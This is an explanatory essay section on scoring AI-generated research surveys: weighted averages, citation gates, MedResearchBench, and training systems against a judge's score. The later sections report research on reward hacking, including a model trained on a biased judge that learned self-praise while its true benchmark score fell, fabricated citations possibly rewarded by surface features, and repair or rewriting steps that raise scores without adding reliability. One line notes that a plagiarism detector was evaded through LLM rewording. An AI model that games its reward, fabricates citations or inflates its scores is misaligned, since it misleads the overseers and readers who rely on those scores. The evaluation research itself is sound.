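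The experts also differed in what they valued, so "human preference" isn't a single standard. One expert's preferences followed answer recall and relevance most closely, while another gave much more weight to citation recall. Five experts are too few to show how common each view is.

Preferences are still useful for ranking systems. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking and the experts' was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for individual reports. When Hwang and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the experts agreed, the correlation for systems rose to 0.60.

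### How an average hides a failure

Combining the separate results into one score can hide a failure on citations. For example, if content counts for 80% and citations for 20%, with both measured from 0 to 1, a text that scores 1 on content and 0 on citations still gets 0.8 overall.

| | Content | Citations | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = **0.84** |
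| Survey B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.95 = **0.83** |

Survey A wins although most of its citations fail, because with these weights its lead of 0.15 in content outweighs its deficit of 0.55 in citations. B would win if content counted for 78% instead of 80%, and nobody could justify preferring one of those weights to the other.

Some scoring schemes give accuracy even less influence. *Agentic AutoSurvey* (2025) grades 12 aspects of a survey in three groups, weighted 60%, 20% and 20%. Accuracy is one of four aspects in the first group. If the four count equally, accuracy makes up 15% of the total, and a survey with no marks for accuracy could still score 85%.

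Yang and colleagues recalculated the overall grades in their DeepSurvey tests with three sets of weights to see whether the weighting mattered. This is good practice for any combined score, because a ranking that changes with reasonable weights isn't a reliable basis for a decision.

A report of separate results could look like this invented one for the 400 surveys, which contain 16,000 references.

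| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference existence | 98.5% of references found, and 130 surveys with at least one untraceable reference | None, since the check covered every reference | A program, with a person confirming each flag |
| Citation support | 60 of 100 sampled claims | 50% to 70% | Two people with the full papers |
| Factual truth | 82 of the same 100 claims true, 6 false and 12 undecided | 74% to 90% true | The same people, searching for other evidence |
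| Content quality | 4.0 out of 5 | 3.9 to 4.1 | An unrelated judge, corrected with 50 expert grades |

Readers can see that the surveys are well written and mostly true but their citations are a poor guide to the evidence. Averaging the four results would hide this. The report should also give the judge's exact version and prompt, explain how the evaluator chose the texts and claims, and state how well the judge agreed with people, as Arawjo recommends.

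### What a gate costs when the checker is wrong

If the evaluator needs a single verdict, a gate is safer than an average. With a minimum citation score of 0.70, Survey A fails regardless of its content grade, and Survey B passes. A gate suits faults that good writing can't make up for, such as invented references in a medical text.

A gate also turns the checker's mistakes into rejections. Suppose a survey has 40 references, all real, and the checker wrongly flags 5.2% of real references, as CiteAudit did with errors from real manuscripts. If the errors are independent, a rule that fails any survey with a flagged reference would reject 1 − 0.948⁴⁰, or 88%, of such surveys. A rule that allowed up to two flags would still reject about a third.

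Confirming the flags by hand solves most of this problem and would take about two lookups per sound survey. *Six Times the Rate*, a blog post by Applied Symbiotic Intelligence, describes an audit of 300 sampled ICLR 2026 papers in which GPTZero flagged 90 and people confirmed fabricated citations in 50 of those. An automatic gate would have rejected all 90, including the 40 with no confirmed fabrications.

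For citation support, the evaluator should compare the minimum with the whole confidence interval. If the minimum is 65% and the interval runs from 50% to 70%, the sample is too small to decide, and checking more claims is fairer than failing the text. The evaluator should also publish the underlying result, because readers who see only "fail" can't distinguish a survey that missed the minimum by one point from one with no real references.

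### A benchmark with a citation gate

MedResearchBench (2026) combined a gate with a weighted total. It compared six AI systems that used data from a large US health survey to write medical research papers on three tasks. It scored the papers on six dimensions, including citation integrity, the accuracy of reported numbers and compliance with reporting guidelines. It used programs to check the citations, fixed rules to test compliance, and several language models to judge other aspects.

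The share of hallucinated references ranged from 2.9% to 36.8%. A low citation score on a task capped the total a system could receive, and this cap affected four of the six systems. The researchers then added a step to the best system to verify its references and replace faulty ones. Its citation integrity rose from 40.0 to 90.9 out of 100, and its weighted total rose from 68.9 to 81.8.

A single language model ranked this system last, with a score of 55.5, while the full method ranked it first, with 81.8. This supports using external checks, but the gap between the scores may exaggerate the disagreement. If the single model graded the papers before the repair, its score should be compared with the full method's pre-repair score of 68.9.

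The researchers concluded that citation integrity was the decisive dimension of quality. The gate partly built in that conclusion by capping the total score when citations were poor. Including uncapped totals would make the results more informative.

In a review on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, Matt Spick objected that the repair step shows how easily a system can game the measure. The benchmark checked whether the replacement references existed in Crossref or PubMed, but not whether they were relevant to the claims. A system could therefore replace an invented reference with any real paper and score higher without becoming more trustworthy. Spick added that his group had easily evaded iThenticate, a program that detects copied text, by having a language model alter the sentences.

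Replacing an invented reference with a real one fixes a fault, so a measure of reference existence should rise. The increase misleads only if readers take it as evidence that the citations support the text. Adding a check of citation support would prevent this misreading, because an arbitrary real paper would usually fail it. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) scores a source's relevance and its factual support for the claim as separate criteria. To pass both, a repair program would need to find a paper containing the claim or change the claim to match the paper, and either would improve the text.

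This reply doesn't fully answer Spick. A repair program could still delete every claim that is hard to support, or choose the one weak study that supports a claim and ignore ten that don't. It could also learn the mistakes of the checker that scores it. The final check should therefore use a different checker from the repair step, and people should examine some of the replacements.

The PREreview assessment also points out that one table lists two faulty references out of 49 (4.1%) but gives the rate as 2.9%. The researchers chose the benchmark, thresholds and competing systems themselves and did not preregister their plan. The study's evidence that a citation gate can change a ranking is therefore stronger than its evidence for the exact scores.

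### When developers optimise for the judge's score

The repair step raised a score after the papers were written, but developers can also train a model to score well. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a reward. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research systems, lists a judge's score as one of two common rewards in this kind of training. In the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), the reward for writing reports comes mainly from a judge that applies a list of criteria.

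This training improves the text as long as only better writing raises the judge's score. But if the judge also rewards an irrelevant feature, the model can learn to supply that instead. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created such a bias on purpose in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small Qwen model on medical conversations, using the ordinary judge's score as the reward. In other runs, they added a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise.

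| Training | Score on the medical benchmark |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| Ordinary judge | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for a blessing | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

With the self-praise bonus, the reward kept rising during training while the score without the bonus stalled or fell, and the model ended up worse than before. Someone who saw only the reward would have thought the model was improving. The biases were artificial. In two of the eight combinations of task and bias, the model never learned to exploit the bias, so a biased judge doesn't always ruin training.

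*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether something similar explains invented references. It compared open models before and after post-training, the stage at which a model learns to follow instructions and give answers people like. Asking for citations greatly increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two effects. A scoring model given only surface features of the citations, and not whether they existed, rated the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time because they contained more citations.

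The results fit the idea that training rewarded the appearance of scholarship. But post-trained models are also better at following instructions, so they may invent references because the user asked for some. Naboulsi's answer is "possibly, but not proven", since he did not change the reward during training.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, use a mathematical model to explain how a whole research community could drift in this direction. Authors choose between research aimed at acceptance and more exploratory research. Reviewers choose between checking carefully and relying on superficial signs of quality. An author's payoff is the chance of acceptance minus the cost of the work, and the model's illustrative numbers give these payoffs:

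| Author's choice | If all reviews are careful | If all reviews are superficial |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented research | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory research | 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |

Exploratory research has a payoff 0.10 higher than acceptance-oriented work under careful review and 0.30 lower under superficial review. The payoffs are equal when a quarter of reviews are superficial, so authors begin to switch to acceptance-oriented work while most reviews are still careful. This increases reviewers' workload, and once more than half of the authors have switched, superficial reviewing has the higher payoff for reviewers, which in turn gives authors more reason to switch.

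The community can settle into one of two stable states, one with exploratory research and careful reviews, the other with acceptance-oriented research and superficial reviews. Both have an acceptance rate of 65%. If an accepted exploratory paper is worth 1 and an accepted acceptance-oriented paper is worth 0.6, the average scientific value per submission is 0.65 in the first state and 0.39 in the second. Someone who only counted publications would miss this 40% loss.

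The loss depends on the assumed values. If acceptance-oriented papers were worth 1.2 instead, the second state would be better, at 0.78. Liu and colleagues present the model as a warning about a mechanism, not a forecast, and they haven't estimated its numbers from real conferences.

The model also shows why a few audits may not be enough. If careful audits, rather than superficial review, decide the outcome for more than 75% of submissions, exploratory research has the higher payoff again. Below that level, a community already in the worse state can stay there. The 75% comes from the invented payoffs, so it isn't a target for real evaluations. But a developer who trains a system on a judge's score faces the same incentive. If external checks rarely affect the reward, writing for the judge remains the better strategy.

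Developers can test whether a system has learned to exploit one judge's quirks by scoring its output with another judge that played no part in the training or revision. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises papers in response to an AI reviewer. A second reviewer, whose comments the system never saw, also gave higher scores as the revisions went on. This is evidence that the system did not exploit quirks specific to the first reviewer.

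Two judges can share a preference, so their agreement is limited evidence that the science improved. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that cosmetic rewriting by a language model, at about $0.25 per paper, can raise AI reviewers' scores without improving the research. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) cautions that a reviewer's higher score for a revised passage doesn't show that its claims are better supported.

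An evaluator should therefore also check claims against their sources before and after the optimisation, using a checker that didn't supply the reward. If the judge's score rises while citation support stays the same or falls, the system has learned to score higher without becoming more reliable. The evaluator also needs new human grades after each round of training, because a correction estimated from older texts may not fit the texts a system writes after it has been trained to raise the judge's score.
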